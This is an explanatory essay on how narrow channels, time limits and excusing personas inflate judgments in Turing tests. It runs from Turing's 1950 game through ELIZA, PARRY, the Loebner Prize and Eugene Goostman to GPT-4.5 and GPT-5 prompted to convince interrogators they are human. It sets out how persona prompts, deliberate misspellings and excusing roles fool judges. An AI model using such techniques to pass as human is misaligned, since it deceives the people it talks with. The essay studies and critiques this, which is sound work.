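# How restricted interaction channels affect judgments of machine humanlikeness and competence

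## What a restricted channel is and how its effect can be measured

People who judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually see little of it. In the Turing test, the best-known experiment of this kind, a person exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner, often for no more than five minutes, and then says whether the partner was a human or a machine. Many other judgments rest on even less, such as one answer, a transcript of somebody else's conversation, or a description read beforehand. The verdict depends on the conditions of the interaction as well as on the machine, since a machine that seems human or clever over five minutes of typing may seem less so over an hour or on the telephone. The problem is to determine how much these conditions contribute to the verdict and how much the machine does.

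The *channel* is everything through which a judge can get information about a system: the medium, the length of the encounter, the permitted topics, the chance to ask questions, and any access to tools or records. The *judge* is the person who gives the verdict, and a judge who can ask questions is an *interrogator*. In a Turing test, the human or machine being judged is the *witness*. An experiment with only one channel cannot show how much of the verdict is due to the machine and how much to the channel. To separate the two, researchers have to test the same machine through a second channel or know the correct verdict from another source.

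### Turing's game and its text channel

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) calls the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaces it with a game. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator mix them up. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and probably does best by telling the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

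The players answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter, which sends typed text down a wire. The immediate reason is that a voice would give the man away. Turing's larger reason is that text separates a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he thought it as unfair to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty competition as to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may brag about their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot says the teleprinter filters out differences that have no bearing on whether computers can think.

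Turing narrowed the channel deliberately to make the test fairer. Whether hiding the body distorts a verdict depends on what the verdict is for. Using only text removes the distraction of a missing face when judges are deciding whether a machine can think, but it removes relevant evidence when they are deciding whether customers would accept the machine as a person across a shop counter.

A text channel carries pauses and mistakes as well as words, and a machine can imitate those too. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The mistake may well be deliberate, since Turing remarks a little later that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would at once expose a man pretending to be a machine.

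The paper is also the source of the two numbers most often attached to the test. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Later commentators and organisers turned this prediction into a pass mark, under which a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges in five minutes. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, call that a misinterpretation. They take the pass mark from the game between the man and the woman, so a machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than they do at telling the man from the woman. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, consider the 30% mark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition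 of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters that Turing fixed only for his prediction. Turing did not require a time limit, as the entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, so an interrogator could in principle go on until confident.

In a BBC radio discussion two years later, in 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with "no questions barred", as his colleague Max Newman put it. His earlier forecast was fifty years for a moderate rate of error after five minutes of questioning. The two forecasts are consistent if Turing expected a wider channel to make the test much harder for the machine, but he may also have changed his mind.

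### Ways to narrow a channel

Experimenters usually restrict a channel in more than one way at once, and each kind of restriction deprives the judge of different information. Changing the *medium* from speech to text removes tone, accent and timing within a sentence, while replacing a meeting in person with any kind of call removes physical presence. Limiting the *time* reduces the number of questions and hides faults that take a while to appear, such as the machine repeating itself or contradicting something it wrote half an hour earlier. Limiting the *topic* keeps the judge away from subjects on which the machine is weak. Turing wanted no limit on topic. His 1950 game allows questions about almost any field of human endeavour, and in 1952 he said that the judge could ask anything.

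*Interactivity* is the judge's freedom to choose the next question. Someone who reads a finished transcript sees the answers to another person's questions and cannot ask a follow-up question when in doubt. *Access to records* means being able to see logs, source documents and the machine's written reasoning, or to check a claim with a calculator or search engine. A judge without this access has to take an answer at face value.

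*Prior description*, meaning what somebody tells the judge about the system before the encounter, differs from the other restrictions because it adds information instead of withholding evidence. It often changes the standard the judge applies. Turing's interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses this point to answer the complaint that the test is too easy. Many simple programs have fooled people who suspected nothing, but it is harder to fool a questioner who is trying to identify the machine.

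A channel is restricted only in comparison with another channel and in a particular respect, so a test can be narrow in one respect and open in another. Jones and Bergen, for example, limited their interrogators to a text window, messages of at most 300 characters and five minutes, but let them ask what they liked and warned them that the witness might be an AI.

### Inflation, and two routes to it

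*Inflation* is the amount by which a judgment made through a restricted channel exceeds the judgment made through a fuller one, or exceeds the true value, if known. If listeners on the telephone rate a machine's humanlikeness at 40 out of 100 and readers of its typed replies rate it at 60, the text channel has inflated the rating by 20 points relative to the telephone. If hurried graders accept 80% of a machine's answers when only 65% of them are correct, the inflation is 15 points relative to the truth. Inflation can also be negative, because a narrow channel may make a machine look worse, for instance by cutting off the long explanations it does well.

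A fuller channel is an imperfect reference point because it may carry misleading cues of its own, so a lower rating through it is not necessarily more accurate. The truth is a firmer standard, but it exists only for some questions, such as whether a sum is correct, and not for how humanlike a machine is. A Turing test can obscure this because every witness's true identity is known, so each verdict of "human" on a machine is an error. Yet a machine that behaved exactly like a person would be judged human as often as people are, and it would be odd to attribute all of those errors to the channel. For humanlikeness, then, the useful comparison is usually with a fuller channel, together with a human judged through the same channel as the machine.

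That human is the *comparator*, the person against whom the experimenters measure the machine. A restricted channel can inflate judgments of the machine in two ways. It can hide the machine's faults, as when five minutes are too short for the machine to lose track of the conversation, or when the judge has no way to check its facts. It can also hide the comparator's strengths. A mechanic who has to diagnose an engine by text message cannot listen to it. If a machine then matches the mechanic, the result overstates the machine's relative ability even if the machine has no hidden faults, because the channel kept the mechanic from working normally.

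A user who relies on the machine will eventually encounter any faults the channel hid. If the channel instead hid the comparator's strengths, the machine may perform as well in use as it did in the test, but it would be wrong to conclude that it can replace the mechanic in the garage.

### Two formats and one scale

Turing tests come in two formats. In a *three-party test*, Turing's 1950 design, the judge questions a human and a machine and must say which is the human. The machine's score is its *win rate*, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. In a *two-party test*, the judge questions a single witness and says "human" or "machine". The witness's score is its *judged-human rate*, the share of encounters in which the judge says "human". Turing described this format in the radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). In his version,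 a jury questions one hidden party at a time and judges many times, and the hidden party is sometimes a real man. Turing saw a risk that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a man might say "machine" every time without proper thought.

No machine would ever fool a jury that called every witness a machine, but the jury's verdicts would carry no information. Such a jury has an extreme *response bias*, a general readiness to give one verdict whatever the evidence. Psychologists separate response bias from *sensitivity*, which is how well judges can tell two kinds of witness apart, using signal detection theory, a standard method developed for experiments on perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard this separation as the theory's major contribution to psychology.

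The theory assumes that each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how human the witness seems. These impressions vary even between conversations with the same kind of witness, but they are higher on average for humans than for machines. The judge says "human" when the impression is above a threshold called the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more verdicts of "human" for both people and machines. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the judge cannot tell humans from machines.

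Accuracy depends both on how well people can tell two kinds of item apart and on how readily they give one of the answers. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with two imaginary people who take a memory test for faces. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and scores 84% correct. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones, and scores 74%. Their d′ is about 2 in both cases, which means that they tell old faces from new ones about equally well and the second person scores lower because they say "old" more readily.

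For a two-party Turing test the calculation is short:

d′ = z(judged-human rate for humans) − z(judged-human rate for machines)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives z = 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Calculating d′ requires the judged-human rates for both the machine and the humans, because nobody can tell from the machine's rate alone whether the machine was convincing or the judges readily judged anyone to be human.

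In a three-party test the judge has two impressions at once and picks the witness with the higher one. The difference between the impressions has an average of d′. Because each impression brings its own scatter, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1. The judge is right whenever the difference comes out positive, which happens with probability

Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a proportion. The machine's predicted win rate is whatever remains. The criterion has dropped out of the calculation, since the judge no longer decides whether a witness is human enough, only which of the two is more so. The result does assume an unbiased judge, in the sense of one who does not favour, say, whichever witness appears on the left.

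We can try this with numbers from Jones and Bergen's two-party test, which used human witnesses, OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| Witness | Judged-human rate | z | d′ (humans against this witness) | Predicted three-party win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 67% | 0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.10 | 0.34 | about 40% |
| ELIZA | 22% | −0.77 | 1.21 | about 20% |

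For GPT-4, the difference is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. Dividing by √2 gives 0.24, and Φ(0.24) is 0.595, so a judge who compared GPT-4 and a person side by side should pick the person nearly 60% of the time. For ELIZA, the figure is about 80%.

These predictions are rough. With about a hundred games per witness, the 95% interval around GPT-4's d′ runs from roughly zero to 0.7, which corresponds to a win rate between 31% and 50%. The formula also assumes that impressions of humans and of machines vary equally widely. Stanislaw and Todorov call that assumption particularly suspect, and it cannot be tested with yes-or-no verdicts alone. In addition, the 2024 rates pool some 400 interrogators who played one game each, presumably with different criteria. These differences add noise in a two-party test and make d′ look too small. Judges in a three-party test each apply the same criterion to both witnesses,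 so they might do better than predicted, but they would have to divide their five minutes between two witnesses.

Researchers also cannot use d′ alone to distinguish the two routes to inflation. If d′ falls when they narrow the channel, the averages have moved closer together, perhaps because the machine came to seem more human or perhaps because the comparator came to seem less so. The raw rates don't settle the matter either, because a judge may also adopt a new criterion in a new channel, which moves both rates at once. Researchers need other evidence, such as what the judges noticed or what the comparator was unable to do.

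### Reading percentages from the two formats

A judged-human rate of 54% is not the same as a win rate of 54%. In the two-party format, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, so they failed to identify it as a machine more often than they would have by chance. But the same interrogators judged people to be human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 should have lost about three in five games in a side-by-side comparison.

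The judged-human rate can also change while sensitivity stays the same. If d′ is 0.34 and suspicious judges call real people human only 40% of the time, they will call the machine human 28% of the time. If more trusting judges call real people human 80% of the time, the machine's rate rises to 69%. The predicted win rate is about 40% in both cases. Reports that give only the judged-human rate would therefore make machines that are equally easy to tell from people look very different.

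This confusion has affected the use of Turing's forecast, which concerned the three-party game. In that game, a 70% chance of correct identification corresponds to a d′ of 0.74. With judges like those of 2024, a machine at that level would be judged human about 38% of the time in a two-party test. An organiser who instead uses the forecast's 30% error rate as the two-party pass mark makes the test easier to pass, by an amount that depends on how suspicious the judges are. By the converted standard, GPT-4 had reached the level of Turing's forecast by 2024, and ELIZA had not.

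The conversion also shows how far a poor channel can carry a machine. As a channel loses information, the judge's impressions of the two witnesses become harder to tell apart, and d′ shrinks towards zero. At zero the judge is tossing a coin, and the machine wins half its three-party games. Loss of information cannot take it any further, because a judge who reads the remaining evidence correctly never does worse than a coin. (The two-party format has no such ceiling. With an empty channel, every witness's judged-human rate equals the judge's general readiness to say "human", and that might be 90%.)

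A three-party win rate reliably above 50% therefore needs another explanation. It corresponds to a negative d′, which Stanislaw and Todorov attribute, in ordinary laboratory tasks, to sampling error or to people confusing the response buttons. Neither is likely to explain much in a large Turing test. Judges who pick the machine as human 70% of the time tell the two witnesses apart as well as judges who pick it 30% of the time, so they are getting information through the channel but misreading it. They might, for example, take spelling mistakes as a sign of a person when the machine's operators have told it to make more of them than people do. A narrow channel can make this worse by removing the cues that judges read correctly and leaving the spelling, but only if judges already hold the wrong belief about spelling.

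## Early programs given excusing roles and narrow topics: ELIZA, PARRY, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

When a witness might be a machine, a reply that ignores the question is evidence that it is one. But the reply has an ordinary human explanation if the judge believes the witness is a therapist, a psychiatric patient or a child writing in a foreign language. Several early programs were given such roles. A role is part of the channel because it gives the judge information about the witness beyond the replies. It also steers the questions towards subjects the program can handle, which a rule limiting the conversation to one topic does more directly.

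### ELIZA's psychotherapist

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for studying conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot. Users typed at a remote typewriter, which also printed the program's replies.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program reads the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in a list of keywords and finds "you". It then tries the templates stored under that keyword until one fits. The template here is: any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It cuts the sentence into four parts:

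1. It seems that
2. you
3. hate
4. me

A reassembly rule attached to the template drops the first part, turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", and puts a stock phrase in front. The program prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle any other verb in the third position the same way, because the procedure doesn't depend on what the verb means. Weizenbaum compares the program to a foreigner with a good ear who catches only "you" and "me" and wants to appear interested.

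Each template has several reassembly rules, which the program uses in rotation so that it doesn't repeat itself too soon. Keywords have ranks, so "I know everybody laughed at me" triggers a reply to "everybody" ("Who in particular are you thinking of") instead of a duller one to "I". If the program finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on" or brings back something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend mentioned near the beginning. The program had stored a sentence containing "my" for an occasion when it had nothing else to print, and reusing it made the reply look like insight. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 words.

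ELIZA's best-known script, or set of rules, made it respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can pretend to know "almost nothing" about the world without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The programmer therefore doesn't need to store facts about boats or anything else.

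Much of the apparent understanding therefore comes from the user, who credits the partner with background knowledge and reasoning. Weizenbaum noted that ELIZA worked best when users were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. He thought that people explain away puzzling replies for a while, and may even think more highly of their partner for them, but that the impression of understanding can collapse once the explanations become too elaborate or contradict each other. He considered drawing valid conclusions from what one hears a better test of understanding than keeping a conversation going, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it received.

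Weizenbaum's evidence about actual users is anecdotal. He writes that some were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he does not say how many, how long they talked or what he had told them beforehand. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recalls a more famous story, in which his secretary wanted to be alone with the program. This story is evidence that she was emotionally involved, not that she mistook ELIZA for a human, because a person can want privacy while knowing that the partner is a program.

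### PARRY's paranoid patient

PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built at Stanford University, played the patient in the interview. It searched each question for signs of hostility. Insults raised a variable called anger, threats raised one called fear, and both raised one called mistrust. The program then picked a ready-made sentence from a list suited to the current levels of these variables. When it recognised nothing in a question, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or brought up a new one.

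Colby's group first tested the program in live interviews. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes how eight psychiatrists each interviewed, by teletype, a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia and a version of the program. A computer relayed the messages and printed them at an even speed, which removed the cues in a person's typing. The psychiatrists believed that both were hospital patients and did not know that one might be a program. They rated how paranoid each reply and each patient seemed on a scale from 0 to 9. A team member sat between the psychiatrist and the program and corrected misspelled questions before they reached it.

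The researchers then mailed transcripts of these interviews to other psychiatrists, who also did not know that a program was involved, and 33 returned ratings. Each had read three interviews: one with the program, one with a paranoid patient and one with a nonparanoid patient. Almost all the paranoia ratings for the nonparanoid patients were zero, so the teletype alone did not make people seem paranoid.

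None of these judges had to say whether a witness was human. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reports a later test in which judges did. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. They explained that one interview in each pair was with a computer model and asked the recipients to decide which.

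| Judges | What they had | Knew about the program? | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 psychiatrists | Live teletype interviews | No | How paranoid? | Program higher 3, patient higher 2, tied 3 |
| 33 psychiatrists | Transcripts | No | How paranoid? | Program higher 12, patient higher 18, tied 3 |
| 41 psychiatrists | Transcripts | Yes | Which is the program? | 21 right, 20 wrong |
| 67 computer scientists | Transcripts | Yes | Which is the program? | 32 right, 35 wrong |

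The paranoia ratings were nearly even overall because they combined two versions of the program that erred in opposite directions. The strong version had delusions about the underworld, and judges rated it more paranoid than the patient 11 times and less paranoid twice. The weak version was merely suspicious, and judges rated it more paranoid than the patient 4 times and less paranoid 18 times. In total, 15 of the 35 judges who did not give a tie rated the program as more paranoid, and Colby and colleagues took this near-even split as support for the simulation. They could fairly say that they could adjust how paranoid the program seemed, but the pooled figure does not show that psychiatrists found it indistinguishable from a patient.

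In the identification test, judges in both professions did about as well as chance. With 41 replies, however, the 95% interval for psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 66% correct, and the upper end would mean a moderate ability to identify the program. All the judges also read the same eight pairs of interviews, which involved very few patients. The 1971 memo reports four patients, while *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter about the same experiments, reports three, one of whom took part six times.

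The more serious restriction was that the interviewers did not know about the program, while the later readers, who did know, could not ask it anything. Colby's group kept the interviewers uninformed because they had found that people who know about a program ask questions designed to expose it and neglect the ones that bear on paranoia. That makes sense for studying a model of paranoia, but it deprives the later readers of the questions they would have needed to detect the program. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that in an ideal test, experts in both psychiatry and computing would conduct the interviews themselves, and that their 1971 model would fail.

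The psychiatrists' recorded comments show how the diagnosis of paranoia excused the program's failures of understanding. In one interview, the program asked whether the doctor knew how the underworld operated. When he asked what it meant, it replied "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense as an answer, and he remarked that his own question hadn't worked too well. He then asked why the patient had mentioned the underworld, and the program asked what information he had about it. He said this kind of evasiveness was common in paranoia. When the program answered a further question by saying that no one has any power over gangsters, he recognised a non sequitur and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. His overall rating rose to 9 when the underworld first came up and stayed there to the end.

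A paranoid person has reasons to dodge questions, suspect the questioner and return to a fixed set of worries. A program does much the same when it cannot parse a sentence and falls back on its stored material. The two are hard to tell apart, particularly for a doctor who is looking for signs of illness and has no reason to suspect software. Three clinicians who tried early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage rather than the paranoia Colby intended, but they still took the program's faults for a human patient's symptoms. The team traced the irrelevant replies that led to this diagnosis to the program's poor grasp of language.

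Weizenbaum responded to the PARRY experiments with a parody, quoted in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994). He announced a model of an autistic child that responded to nothing and needed only a typewriter, with no computer attached. The parody exaggerates, since PARRY did give relevant replies and its two versions differed as intended, but it shows the problem with choosing a role in which failing to respond counts as good acting.

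### The Loebner Prize of 1991

On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston held what its organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded the Loebner Prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event. The prize committee thought no existing program had any chance of passing an unrestricted test, so it added two rules to improve the entrants' chances.

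Each witness, human or machine, had a single topic. The judges had to stay on it and talk as they would with another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Shieber, who served as a referee, recalls the referees trying to work out which questions the rule against trickery allowed. One suggestion was to permit whatever a person might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. Under that test, a judge discussing Washington could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket.

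Ten judges spoke to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The organisers had planned for four people and fifteen minutes, but equipment failed and the press had deadlines. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average, both people ranked above all six programs. Yet five judges placed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Judges placed the other five programs there only three times out of a possible fifty.

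Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which Shieber points out is a style rather than a topic, and one that allows nonsense. Like ELIZA, the program swapped pronouns and returned the judge's own words, which led to mistakes such as a reply ending "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?". Such a sentence would have exposed a program that was supposed to discuss wine, but from Weintraub's it could pass as whimsy. Shieber calls the strategy "PARRY's finesse", admires it as a way round the rules and thinks Weintraub deserved to win.

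The ban on trickery also protected the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, but Shieber told him the rules forbade this. The rules also forbade Weintraub's next idea, asking the same question several times. Dennett, the philosopher who chaired the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that unspoken limits on judges' questions often lead people to greatly overestimate computer systems.

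Shieber's larger objection is that a narrow topic does not necessarily make the task easy. A calculating machine that had to multiply only even numbers would have been no simpler to build, and a person can say almost anything while discussing Shakespeare. When somebody asked Cynthia Clay, the human witness on that subject, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", the referees could not agree whether the question was on topic. Clay answered that it was his brooding. If Shieber is right, the topic rule alone did little for the programs, and they gained more from the ban on probing questions and the freedom to pick a topic that excused bad answers. He argues that under these limits, success no longer supports Turing's inference from conversation to intelligence, and the contest rewards superficial tricks.

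The restrictions could also distort judgments of people. Clay knew so much about Shakespeare that three judges, by Shieber's count, mistook her for a computer. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know that much.

Epstein defended the rules as changes that Turing would have made if he were alive. He also answered a complaint about the scoring. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and after the equipment failure exactly two were. A judge who ranked a program above one of the people therefore had to call that program human to fill the second place. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that three of the five judges whom Weintraub's program fooled had ranked it above one or both of the people. The second point is a good one, because where those judges drew the line between humans and programs cannot explain why they found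 the program more human than a person. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the topic.

*Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) summarises Loebner's reply that the field needed the contest to measure the state of the art. A yearly contest can do that if its rules favour better language processing over better excuses. Shieber doubted it, and imagined a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day. A man with springs on his shoes would have won, and his rivals would have gone on to build bigger springs.

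The organisers later dropped the topic rule, but some entrants still limited the conversation through the character their program played. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the 1998 winner as an Australian program that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and appealing for help over the internet. Judges could ask her anything, but would hardly expect her to know much or to chat about the news.

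### Eugene Goostman

The chatbot Eugene Goostman played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, whose age could explain gaps in his knowledge and whose nationality could explain mistakes in his English. In June 2014, the University of Reading held a contest to mark the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. After five-minute chats, 33% of the judges took Goostman for a human. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised the contest, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, based on the 30% pass mark drawn from Turing's forecast.

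Temtsin and colleagues report that the philosopher Jack Copeland, like them, rejects that reading of the forecast. He also objects that the persona may have made the judges more tolerant of the program's limited ability to communicate. Even someone who accepts the pass mark has reason to be cautious about the result, because 29% of judges at a 2012 contest had taken the same program for a human. The difference between failing and passing was four percentage points, which a few verdicts could account for.

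Copeland's point about tolerance is plausible, but we can't tell from the contest result how large the effect was. Two-thirds of the judges did not accept Goostman as a boy despite the excuses. To learn how many of the program's mistakes the role explained, we would need to compare it with a real 13-year-old who speaks English as a second language, not with an adult native speaker.

Designers of Turing tests for language models have since written similar excuses into persona prompts, which tell a model to play a particular kind of person. The most successful prompt in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) described someone young and laconic who spelled badly, was poor at mathematics and did not know much. Temtsin and colleagues think the persona in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study strongly resembles Goostman, and suspect that the prompt's social engineering may explain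 GPT-4's success there.

### ELIZA among the language models

Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment also included a version of ELIZA with the therapist script. Interrogators knew they might be talking to an AI, had up to five minutes and were not told to act like patients. They judged ELIZA human in 22% of its 171 games, compared with 66% for human witnesses and 20% for the best version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then about a year old.

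The researchers examined the conversations and the reasons interrogators gave. ELIZA's replies were noncommittal, so it seldom got a fact wrong or showed suspiciously obscure knowledge. It also lacked the friendliness, helpfulness and long-windedness that people had learned to expect from chatbots. Some interrogators thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model and concluded that it was a person being deliberately uncooperative. Their suspicion was reasonable because the test ran on a public website, where some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun.

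Here the interrogators themselves gave the program an excusing role, based on what they believed AI systems had become. A user in 1966 might have doubted that a computer could hold such a conversation at all, while some users in 2023 thought the conversation was too poor to come from a computer. Both beliefs favoured ELIZA, but the second helped it only a little. The rates of 66% for people and 22% for ELIZA give a d′ of about 1.2, so interrogators as a group could tell them apart fairly well. ELIZA's rate was 15% in interrogators' first games, before they had any practice, but there were only 39 of those games.

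### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tested the same program with and without its excuse while keeping everything else the same. Weintraub's program did far better than its rivals in 1991, but the programs differed as well as their topics. Both versions of PARRY played patients, with different degrees of paranoia. ELIZA comes closest to such a test, because people met it as a therapist in the 1960s and as an unknown stranger in 2023. But Weizenbaum left no success rate for the 1960s conversations, and the 2023 judges were used to much better programs. The 2023 study also tested GPT-4 with many prompts, and it was judged human between 6% and 50% of the time, depending on the prompt. Most of the prompts differed in several ways at once, including personality and spelling, so this range does not isolate the effect of an excuse.

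In 1966, Weizenbaum had already proposed making ELIZA worse in controlled steps to find the point at which people stopped believing they were talking to a person, and he asked what part the initial instructions played in that belief. An experimenter could have introduced PARRY to half the interviewers as a paranoid patient and to the other half as a hospital clerk, and compared the results. The experiment would also need human witnesses in both roles, since an odd role changes how judges see people as well as programs. In informal trials, Colby and colleagues noticed that when a human witness joked or played games instead of answering as the interviewer expected, ordinary judges could not distinguish that person from a program with a limited understanding of language.

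## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in five-minute and fifteen-minute Turing tests

The early experiments never compared the same machine with and without a character to play. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, made that comparison with two language models, using the format Turing described in 1950. They released a preprint in March 2025, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the finished paper in May 2026, with an added experiment that used fifteen-minute conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators picked it as the human, instead of the real person, in 73% of five-minute games.

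### The split screen, the players and the prompts

The interrogator chatted with two witnesses, one human and one machine, in side-by-side windows laid out like a messaging app, and wrote first in each. Nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters at a time, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that speed would not reveal which witness it was. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human, marked their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. The median conversation had eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so interrogators typically judged each witness on about four short replies.

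Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, who took part for course credit. They also recruited 158 people, with an average age of 39, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order. They were not told whether their verdicts were right.

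In those four rounds as interrogator, each participant met four kinds of machine:

- GPT-4.5 with the persona
- Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, with the same persona
- one of these two models without the persona
- a baseline, which was either GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, or ELIZA

Nobody questioned the GPT-4.5 persona more than once, so its score does not depend on a few gullible people who met it repeatedly. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

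Both prompts included the instruction "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human". They also supplied facts that a human participant would know, such as the rules of the game, recent news, and the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses on campus. The persona prompt added a young, rather introverted character who was familiar with internet culture and fond of slang. The prompt without a persona therefore gave the model the rules and the goal, but no instructions on how to seem human.

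The researchers preregistered the study, publicly recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Their main prediction was that interrogators would do no better than chance against the models with personas. Bored interrogators clicking at random would also produce this result, so ELIZA served as a check. If interrogators reliably picked the person over ELIZA, they were paying enough attention to notice at least a large difference. A model passed a test if ELIZA's win rate in that test was significantly below 50% and the model's was not.

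### Win rates with and without the persona

| Witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
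| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Prompting GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its win rate from 36% to 73%, with the same model, time limit and text box. Without the persona, it did not score significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Its knowledge and fluency were evidently of little use in this game without instructions about what sort of person to imitate.

GPT-4o's 21% is weak evidence of how human that model can seem, because the researchers never tested it with the persona, as *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. In an earlier two-party test by Jones, Bergen and colleagues, interrogators judged GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had a persona. The two formats' percentages are not comparable, but the prompt made a large difference to GPT-4.5 and Llama, so it would probably make some difference to GPT-4o.

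ELIZA's 23% win rate is close to the figure of about 20% predicted from its 2024 two-party results, which suggests that the conversion between the formats is roughly right for a weak machine.

Llama's overall win rate of 56% averages two different results. People on Prolific picked Llama over the human significantly more often than chance, while undergraduates picked it in 45% of games. The undergraduate result counts as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%, but with 108 games the 95% interval runs from 36% to 55%. The students may have been somewhat able to recognise Llama, but the study was too small to detect this. GPT-4.5's win rate was well above 50% in both groups, so its result does not have this weakness.

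### Tripling the time

Jones wrote in a post that Popular AI reproduces that five minutes "turns out to feel quite short". He and Bergen ran a third preregistered experiment, with 205 new participants from Prolific, to find out whether interrogators just needed more time. Every game lasted the full fifteen minutes, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

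GPT-5 and Llama both passed again. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, which was only marginally above chance after statistical correction. They picked Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

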